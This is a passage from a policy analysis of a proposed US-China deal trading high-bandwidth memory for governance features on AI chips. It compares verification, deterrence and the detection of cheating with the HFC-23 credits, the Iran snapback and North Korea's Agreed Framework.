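Under a separate plan for phasing out the refrigerant, China then reported new cuts in its HFC-23 emissions of 45 percent in 2015, 93 percent in 2016 and 98 percent in 2017. Together with India's measures, these should have brought global emissions down by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017. Emissions rose instead, reaching a then-record 15,900 tonnes in 2018. If China's figures were right, India's emissions would have had to increase by 690 percent to account for the gap. Stanley and colleagues conclude that China probably missed its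 target, though they allow that factories may have been making undeclared refrigerant. A 2024 update, *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, found that emissions peaked at 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and were 14,100 tonnes in 2023, still several times what the reported cuts implied.

The per-unit reward encouraged factories to make more of the gas. After the credits and audits ended, China reported cuts that did not show up in atmospheric measurements. Those reports came too late to earn credits, so the case doesn't show that Chinese factories lied to collect them. Because payment and auditing stopped together, it is hard to say which of them had kept the earlier reports honest.

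For chips, the first failure suggests that a reward should never be worth more than the chip. Otherwise, Huawei could profit from making poor chips with excellent governance features. The first failure also suggests caution about basing allowances on past output. If China's memory ration depended on how many chips it made in the year before signing, China would have a strong incentive to make more chips that year or overstate its output. Negotiators could use an earlier year, for which Samsung's and TSMC's records exist, but they would then have to decide how to treat new fabs, a problem the HFC-23 board never solved.

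### Deposits and amnesties

A deposit adds to *L* without giving China anything it could use to make chips. Suppose China leaves a sum worth 20 with a third country for the life of the agreement. *L* would never fall below 30, even after Washington's last payment, when the threshold would be 25 percent instead of 50. The third country would have to hold the deposit until inspectors had finished checking the final year.

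A custodian for China's deposit would be hard to find. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so China would want a custodian outside the Western alliance and a panel that the United States couldn't control. It would probably also want the United States to make a deposit, which China would keep if the United States left the arrangement without a finding against China. Congress would find a US deposit hard to vote for, but it would answer China's most reasonable complaint about the arrangement.

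An amnesty for smuggled chips could reduce *V*. Without one, declaring the chips honestly would give American prosecutors a list of evidence, so the owners would have to hide them from the first day, creating a hidden stock whether or not Beijing wanted one. Owners who could register their chips and use them openly would have less reason to hide them. If an amnesty reduced *V* from 10 to 6, the threshold with *L* at 40 would fall from 20 to 13 percent. Inspectors would also have a longer list to check against, so they could recognise an unlisted chip more easily.

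The amnesty should offer only immunity. Paying for each old chip declared would repeat the HFC-23 mistake, since China could make or smuggle in more chips before the deadline, or declare chips that didn't exist. Even immunity alone would encourage a last rush of smuggling if traders expected it. The negotiators should therefore set a single cut-off date, earlier than the day they announce it.

Disclosure could also earn leniency later on. Suppose Beijing discovers that a company has disabled the features in one of its data centres. Beijing loses 5 if it reports the company, and 40 if it says nothing and inspectors find out. Provided the hidden chips are of no use to Beijing, reporting is better if the chance of detection is above 12.5 percent. Competition authorities make a similar offer to members of price-fixing cartels, who can often escape punishment by being the first to confess. Leniency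 does nothing about violations that Beijing has ordered, except perhaps to give it a less damaging way out of one it has come to regret.

### Iran and the automatic return of sanctions

All these structures depend on somebody withdrawing the benefit. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained the most ambitious attempt to make withdrawal automatic. Iran limited its enrichment of uranium and accepted close inspection, and in January 2016 the United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted many of their sanctions.

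Restoring UN sanctions would normally take a Security Council vote, which Russia or China could veto, so the negotiators made their return the default. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Diplomats called this procedure "snapback", and it was due to expire in October 2025.

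The Iran nuclear deal did not protect Iran against an American withdrawal. In May 2018 President Trump left the deal and reimposed American sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the nuclear limits. The sanctions also threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran, so Iran lost most of the economic benefit even though UN sanctions stayed lifted. Astral Codex Ten says that the deal "barely made it two years", which is about right for American participation, but the other parties tried to continue without the United States.

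Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and began to exceed them in July 2019. By then it had little left to lose, so *L* was small. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback, but most of the Council replied that a country that had left the deal could not use its procedures.

Britain, France and Germany could have triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran at any time, but they hoped to save the nuclear agreement and waited until 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the clause allowing this expired. By then Iran had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far from weapons grade, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June. The Security Council failed to agree to keep the sanctions lifted, and they returned on 28 September. Russia and China called their return invalid and said they would not recognise it.

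The legal mechanism worked as its drafters intended, because no veto could stop it. It was much less impressive as a deterrent, because it was automatic only after someone triggered it, and that took six years from Iran's first open breach. The case can't settle whether this kind of threat keeps a country in compliance, since the American exit had already removed most of what Iran stood to lose. Iran did comply while it was receiving relief, but that period lasted little more than two years.

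A chip agreement could end benefits automatically, without any government having to accuse another of cheating. For example, export licences for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could lapse every three months unless inspectors confirmed that they had completed their visits. Some countries' refusal to take part would also matter less than it did for sanctions on Iran. Dozens of countries could buy Iranian oil, but South Korean and American companies supply almost all of the world's HBM outside China.

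China would be right to ask for protection from a repeat of 2018. In the threshold, an American exit without cause counts as a false accusation, after which China loses everything it had been promised. If Beijing expects this, complying is worth less to it, and *p* has to be higher. The deposit from Washington would help. So would a clause that reduced China's duties in proportion to any benefits it lost, though that would also give opponents of the deal in Washington a simple way to destroy it.

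### Would revocable benefits make China hedge?

A benefit that Washington can withdraw gives it leverage, and China has spent years trying to escape American leverage. The more China's memory supply depended on American goodwill, the more Beijing would want its own memory factories and a private stock of ungoverned chips. Making the benefit revocable would then raise both *V* and *L*, and might achieve nothing.

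Payment in stages can still be an improvement over payment up front, even if it leads China to hedge more. In the earlier example, it raises *L* from 10 to 40. Hedging would cancel this improvement completely only if it also raised *V* from 10 to 40. If hedging raised *V* to 15, the threshold would be 27 percent, which is worse than 20 but far better than 50. This assumes that China's extra hedging is modest, which nobody can measure in advance.

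China is also already hedging, and would continue even if the benefits were permanent, but the deal's structure can affect whether it hedges openly. If the agreement let China keep, say, six months' worth of memory in a declared warehouse, an American withdrawal would hurt it less and a secret reserve would be less useful. If this brought *V* back from 15 to 10 and reduced *L* from 40 to 35, the threshold would fall from 27 to 22 percent. Washington would give up some leverage but get a more reliable agreement.

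Friedman would approach the same problem through institutions, and recommends starting with narrow obligations and reversible concessions, with third-party dispute resolution, withdrawal periods and domestic legislation that can survive a change of leader. A withdrawal period would be especially useful to China because it would give the country time to prepare for a cut-off. But it would give a cheat the same warning, so the period might have to be long if Washington left the agreement by choice and short after an independent finding of a violation.

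China could also use its dominance of rare earth processing as leverage over the United States. Rare earths are metals used in powerful magnets, and China showed in 2025 that it could restrict their export. This leverage would discourage Washington from leaving the agreement without cause. But it would also make Washington more reluctant to respond to a real violation, so the threat of a response would deter China less.

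### Data centres within the rival's reach

The AI Futures Project proposes a much stronger form of mutual leverage. Computing power would keep growing under its Plan A, so if the deal failed, both countries could restart the race with perhaps ten or even a hundred times the computing power they had when the deal began. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said he wanted the data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it failed, which would put both countries roughly back where they started.

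A summary of the interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Or each could build its own where the other could easily destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that neither would have to bomb the other's homeland. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

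Few measures would raise *L* as effectively as threatening China's new data centres. Ordinary benefits deter less once Washington has delivered them, but the data centres would become more valuable over time. If they were worth 30 to China after one year and 60 after two, *L* would rise from 40 to 70 and the threshold would fall from 20 to 12.5 percent. But Washington could expect to lose its own new data centres in return, so it would be slow to carry out the threat. If it did so for only one in four detected violations, inspectors would need to detect half of all violations to meet the 12.5 percent threshold.

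The online critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has elaborate arrangements for destruction but almost none for settling disputes beforehand. It also says governments would probably use the destruction switch for other purposes. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, Beijing might gain by destroying both countries' data centres during an unrelated dispute. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and thought that even improvising case by case would be better than an open race.

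The critic also questions the trigger. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, and each side knows that the other can see them, whereas the evidence that somebody has started a dangerous AI project might be a disputed judgement by a panel of experts. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, raises a similar difficulty about a related idea, in which governments would deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Under a bargain about chip features, the trigger could be more concrete, such as a data centre full of unregistered chips. But it would also be much less alarming, and hardly anyone would believe that Washington would sacrifice its own data centres over 15,000 ungoverned Ascends.

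Friedman doubts that using data centres as hostages would be stable. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side's submarines would survive a first strike, but an exposed data centre would not. In a crisis, its owner might therefore rush to use it, strike first or react to a false alarm. He also points out that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests and have not offered to take part.

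The main worry in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* may be the deal's collapse rather than cheating. In a reply to a reader, someone who appears to be one of the authors estimates a chance of about 10 percent that a covert project would reach AI better than the top human experts, undetected, before 2040. The same person puts the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade by then at "more like 50%". Hostages make sense as insurance against that kind of collapse. They are poorly suited to a trade of memory for chip features, because such a trade wouldn't freeze a race that could later restart.

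A milder version might suit Beijing better. China could own or rent data centres in a third country, and the host could cut their power for 30 days if inspectors reported a violation. This would not damage the chips, so a mistake would be reversible and Washington would have less reason to hesitate. Beijing would still have to accept that foreigners could switch off Chinese computers, which it accused Nvidia in 2025 of making possible, but it would know where the shutdown control was.

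## Whether a bargain exposes cheating better than a ban

Cutting off memory or electricity deters nobody unless someone first finds a violation. Supporters of the bargain believe that Washington would find more violations under an agreement than it can under the ban. That belief mixes two comparisons. Comparing the bargain with the ban shows what an agreement adds, while comparing it with an agreed prohibition, in which China promises to fit the features but gets no reward, shows what the reward adds.

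China has promised nothing under the American ban, so it can't cheat on it, and the violators are smugglers who break American rules. A bargain would detect more cheating partly because more conduct would count as cheating. A fairer way to compare the two is by how much the United States would learn about China's ungoverned chips while it could still respond.

### What the payment adds

An agreed ban does not always come with inspectors. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, analysed 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 percent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Baker and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and that countries have notoriously violated it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but no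 member has ever obtained one.

Payment isn't the only way to get inspectors in, though. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, watching every truck that left. Moscow received no payment for this, but the United States gave up the same class of missile and let Soviet inspectors watch a plant in Utah.

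If only China fits governance features to its chips, the agreement is one-sided, so China would have to receive something in return, such as memory or chipmaking tools. If American companies fitted the same features and accepted Chinese inspectors, a ban without those inducements might expose cheating just as well.

### Why an agreement might reveal more

The argument for an agreement starts with the requirement that China declare how many chips it makes. Under the ban, Beijing never has to do this, so there is no official figure to compare with a foreign estimate of 1.5 million. If China had declared 1.2 million, any memory invoice or serial number could potentially contradict that figure. A material balance also checks declarations against other records, and its reliability depends on the records that Beijing doesn't control.

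One of the largest suspected diversions under American export controls came to light through a mismatch between the number of chips imported and the number counted on site. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of roughly 50,000 didn't prove that the chips were in China, but investigators then knew how many were unaccounted for.

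The second premise is access to sites, which can vary widely. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre, whether inspections can credibly deter cheating depends partly on how intrusive they may be, whether inspectors work for the other party or an independent body, and whether visits are automatic or must be requested. Of the bilateral treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, 95 percent rely on the parties' own inspectors. A deal between Washington and Beijing would probably do the same, which would increase Beijing's fear of exposing its secrets.

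Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger some inspections automatically. They point out that governments have tended not to demand challenge inspections when the suspect has a great-power patron. China is a great power itself, so it would have this protection without a patron.

An agreement can also forbid concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found ten clauses that forbid a country to interfere with another's national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence, and seven that forbid it to hide things from them. All seventeen were in bilateral treaties. The 1972 missile-defence treaty is one example, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) borrows its wording for a draft treaty on AI.

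The count looks incomplete, because the same draft cites similar language in the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, which is open to every country. The dataset also records where the clauses occur, but not whether they helped anyone detect cheating. Still, the pattern suits a US-China deal better than a worldwide one. If South Korea and the Netherlands had to join because their companies supply memory and lithography scanners, negotiators would have fewer precedents to copy.

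For chips, such a clause would make it a violation to disguise a data centre's cooling towers, regardless of what the data centre contained. Under the ban, China may disguise any building. But the clause would help less than it did for missiles, because chips normally sit under a roof and an ordinary roof doesn't count as concealment. Negotiators would therefore have to forbid particular acts, such as routing a site's electricity through a factory's meter.

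The weakest premise is that insiders would report violations. An engineer who knows about ungoverned chips has no violation to report under the ban, because making them is legal. A bargain would make it a violation, and companies that depended on imported memory might report a rival whose cheating put the supply at risk. The draft treaty on AI would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, but asylum helps only those who can leave China, and probably not the relatives they leave behind.

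A ban could include all of these provisions without offering China a reward. But a reward can persuade China to accept them, and give Washington something to withhold if inspectors can't finish their work.

### The same evidence with and without a promise

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China is hiding chip production. Analysts then find newly made Ascend chips without governance features on sale in Shenzhen. Under a bargain that covers every chip, they would expect to see this in 60 percent of cases in which China was cheating, but in only 5 percent of cases in which it was honest, perhaps because one company had disabled the feature on its own.

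Imagine 1,000 such situations. China is cheating in 200 of them, and the chips turn up in 120. It is honest in the other 800, and they turn up in 40. So the chips turn up 160 times, and in 120 of those, or 75 percent, China is cheating. In general, if *s* is the initial suspicion, *a* the chance of the sign when China cheats and *b* the chance when it doesn't, the new suspicion is

*sa*/(*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

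Under the ban, ungoverned Ascend chips are lawful and everyone expects to see them. If they are equally likely to be on sale whether or not China is making more chips than outsiders think, finding them leaves the probability of that extra production at 20 percent.

| Situation | Sign if cheating | Sign if honest | Suspicion if the sign appears | Suspicion if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain covering every chip | 60% | 5% | 75% | 10% |
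| Bargain with a large military exemption | 60% | 30% | 33% | 13% |
| Bargain, but China hides the sign well | 10% | 5% | 33% | 19% |
| Ban | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The percentages are invented, but the example shows that an agreement makes evidence more useful only if it makes the sign rare among honest countries. A loosely written exemption could remove most of that benefit. The bargain also lets analysts clear China, since suspicion falls to 10 percent when they look and find nothing.

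Under the ban, Washington could still use other evidence to estimate China's computing power. A high serial number on an Ascend chip, for instance, suggests that Huawei has made many of these chips. But Washington would have no Chinese promise to compare the estimate with.

### What the ban has caught

Most evidence of violations of the ban concerns American chips entering China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's computing power.

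Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first method added up the chips reported leaving legitimate supply chains in court cases and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then discounted the weaker allegations and scaled up for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the chips each one sold, then added an allowance for buyers who avoided dealers. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. Epoch AI averaged the simulated results, giving more weight to the first method.

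The two methods agree fairly well, but both involve a lot of guesswork. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and reporters had found between 10 and 80 percent of the diversion, with a median of 25 percent, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud suggest similar rates. Two cases, Megaspeed and one involving the server maker Super Micro, account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversions. If prosecutors had missed those two, the ban would have looked far more effective.

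Detection can also come too late to stop a shipment. Epoch AI says detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. By then the chips in those shipments have been running in China for months or years, so if Epoch AI's median is right, the chance of timely detection must be below 25 percent.

Enforcement has picked up since. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owns a small California computer company, with sending restricted servers through Malaysia and Singapore. In one order, 27 servers went to Kuala Lumpur, and an alleged accomplice soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China. Prosecutors say two Malaysia-based firms paid Lui's company more than $176 million in 2024.

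American prosecutors had brought five cases against 14 defendants by December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers after sending the real ones to China. They also have a recording that allegedly shows a Taiwanese broker, Willy Sun, and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November and agreed to testify if asked. Taiwanese prosecutors have separately charged nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 advanced servers reached China.

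Washington has also closed the easiest route. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, according to National Law Review. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that the government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist soon afterwards, more than two years after it came under investigation.

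These cases show that the ban can also produce insiders, since American prosecutors can offer a broker like Sun a plea deal. They have that leverage because the smuggling passes through American companies, banks and friendly ports. Wafers that go from SMIC to Huawei pass through none of these. Epoch AI estimates smuggling in 2025 at about 480,000 H100-equivalents and Huawei's own production in 2026 at 880,000, so the ban's investigators are already watching the smaller of the two flows.

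Epoch AI's second method also depended on a surprisingly open market. Reselling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertised them and talked to reporters. If a bargain made ungoverned chips illegal there, the dealers might be much harder to find.

### What a bargain could hide

Critics of the bargain can point to the H200 chip trade that President Trump allowed in December 2025. Before then, an H200 in a Chinese army laboratory would have been strong evidence of smuggling. Now it might be a licensed chip, or a licensed chip somebody resold, and investigators have to work out which.

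The licensing reviews don't inspire much confidence. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times investigation, describes New Matrix, a Chinese company that the Commerce Department cleared to assemble H200s into servers. Reporters found its registered office empty, with wires hanging from the ceiling. Its owners have ties to an investment fund that Washington blacklisted in 2024. Another approved assembler, Maginfra, also had a deserted office. Neither case proves that a chip was diverted, but by visiting each address, the reporters found things that the government's review had apparently missed or ignored.

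Supporters can reply that the H200 trade has hardly any of the bargain's protections. If suppliers registered every chip and shipped memory only to packaging plants that inspectors were watching, an unlisted chip would still be evidence of a violation. The hair dryer case suggests the register should rely on something harder to move than a sticker. But the Commerce Department would probably administer parts of the bargain too, and better rules won't help if it still doesn't check addresses.

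The benefits could also give China more computing power than it would have had under the ban. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and the US government had approved more than 879,000. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates those approvals to the six months from December 2025 to May 2026. Since an H200 has about the same raw computing speed as an H100, the approvals cover more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the smuggling through 2025.

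Few of those chips seem to have arrived, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China. But judging by the figures, lawful sales could quickly outgrow the smuggling that the ban was failing to stop.

The best argument for the ban is that a chip China never gets doesn't need inspecting. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats export controls as a source of assurance for this reason, even though prevention isn't normally called verification. The bargain's supporters answer that China makes its own chips regardless. Suppose it would make 1 million ungoverned chips a year under the ban. Under the bargain, imported memory lets it make 1.3 million, of which it hides 100,000 and leaves them ungoverned. China then has 30 percent more chips but 90 percent fewer ungoverned ones. Washington would prefer the bargain if it worried about secret uses and the ban if it worried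 about China's total computing power, and many American officials worry about both.

Another objection is that China would steer inspectors towards declared data centres full of governed chips while doing the work it wanted to hide elsewhere. But honest declarations would help narrow the search for undeclared sites. If satellite analysts had identified 1,000 buildings that might be data centres and China's list explained 800 of them, they could concentrate on the other 200. This works only if the United States keeps its analysts searching and inspectors have the right to visit some of the 200.

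Clean inspections could also create false confidence. In the table, inspectors who expect to catch cheating 60 percent of the time lower their estimate of the chance that China is cheating from 20 percent to 10 after finding nothing. After three independent clean checks, they would put it at about 2 percent. But if China had become so good at hiding the sign that each check caught it only 10 percent of the time, the right estimate would be about 18 percent. The inspectors' estimate would be one-ninth of what it should be, while every report seemed to confirm that the system worked. Practice inspections, in which an American team tries to hide chips from American inspectors, would give a better idea of the real detection rate.

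The ban can also mislead people. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China, according to Head Topics.

### North Korea's plutonium and uranium

North Korea has entered both kinds of agreement, first an unpaid ban and then a paid bargain. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect only in April 1992. North Korea submitted a list of its nuclear material on 4 May. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that its foreign minister, Kim Yong Nam, had promised that the agency could see "anything it likes".

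North Korea said it had separated only about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took samples. Radioactive elements decay at known rates, so the agency's laboratories could tell from the mixture in a sample when the plutonium was separated. The results pointed to several operations over several years. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) reports that the plutonium and waste North Korea had declared did not match the agency's results, which suggested that the country had undeclared plutonium.

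Waste from the earlier operations could have settled the matter. American satellite images showed two structures of the kind used to store such waste, neither of which was on North Korea's list. North Korea had planted trees around them, and IAEA records from late 1992 mention a site that workers had covered and landscaped that autumn. In February 1993 the agency formally asked to visit both locations. North Korea said they were military sites and refused, even after the agency offered to protect any military secrets there. The agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993).

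The North Korean case is strong evidence that declarations and access help expose cheating. Less than a year passed between the false list and a formal finding, and the samples revealed a violation only because there was a list for them to contradict. North Korea had received no special payment for its promise, so the case supports having an agreement, with or without a reward. However, although inspectors proved that the declaration was wrong, they never established how much plutonium was missing. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed the best remaining evidence.

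Under the bargain of October 1994, the Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon, and the United States arranged to supply fuel oil and two modern reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously to check the freeze. The agency considered this only part of the work it was entitled to do under the earlier agreement. North Korea didn't have to comply fully with that agreement until just before the new reactors' key parts arrived, and by 2002 their delivery was scheduled for mid-2005.

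Meanwhile, North Korea was working on enriched uranium, which is another route to a bomb. Inspectors watching a frozen reactor could not have seen this work. American intelligence uncovered the programme, and in October 2002 Washington announced that North Korean officials had admitted it, though North Korea later disputed having done so. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries. North Korea restarted its plutonium facilities and ordered the inspectors out in December.

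Critics of the chip bargain can draw most of their argument from this case. Inspectors watched the declared route for eight years while the other side developed a different one, and the deal postponed the hardest inspections until most of the benefits had been paid for. A chip agreement could repeat the first mistake if it counted only chips with high-bandwidth memory while Huawei built chips that used phone memory and lacked the governance features.

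The charge of false confidence is harder to support, at least against the inspectors, because the IAEA said openly that it "has never had the complete picture" of North Korea's nuclear activities. Seventeen rounds of technical talks after 1994 made no progress on the main questions. If anyone was falsely confident, it was governments that no longer paid attention to the IAEA's caveats.

The framework's defenders can point to what happened without it. The freeze had kept the reactor from making plutonium for eight years, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. Inspectors returned for a time but left again in 2009. In November 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a new hall at Yongbyon with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. It had installed them at its best-known nuclear site, under heavy sanctions and with no inspectors present.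 Outsiders had suspected enrichment but hadn't known about this hall before Hecker's visit.

John Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, argues from the North Korean case that the IAEA's powers can be "as wide or as limited as the parties agree". He considers a willingness to declare every enrichment and reprocessing facility the basic threshold for a lasting deal. The equivalent for chips would be declaring every fab able to make AI processors, including those whose operators say they make something else.

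### When each option detects more

A complete ban exposes smuggling better than a bargain does. When no sales are lawful, any new American chip in China is evidence of a crime, and investigators can trace the payments through countries that cooperate. A ban reveals much less about the chips China makes itself, which each year make up a larger share of what Washington wants to know about.

A bargain should expose more cheating in Chinese fabs and data centres than a ban, provided it covers nearly all AI chips, keeps exemptions countable and lets inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice. China's first declaration must also come while foreign companies still hold records that could contradict it. Without those terms, inspectors would be placed much like those at Yongbyon, and China would still receive the bargain's benefits.

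A ban that gave China nothing in return but had the same inspections would detect as much cheating as the bargain, and it wouldn't add to China's computing power. But Beijing would have little reason to sign one unless American chips came under the same rules.

Washington could also combine the two approaches, keeping its controls on finished American chips and prosecuting smugglers while trading memory for governance features. It would keep much of the evidence about smuggling that the ban provides and gain some about Chinese production. Beijing would get less from this arrangement, but perhaps not much less, since it has shown so little interest in buying the H200.
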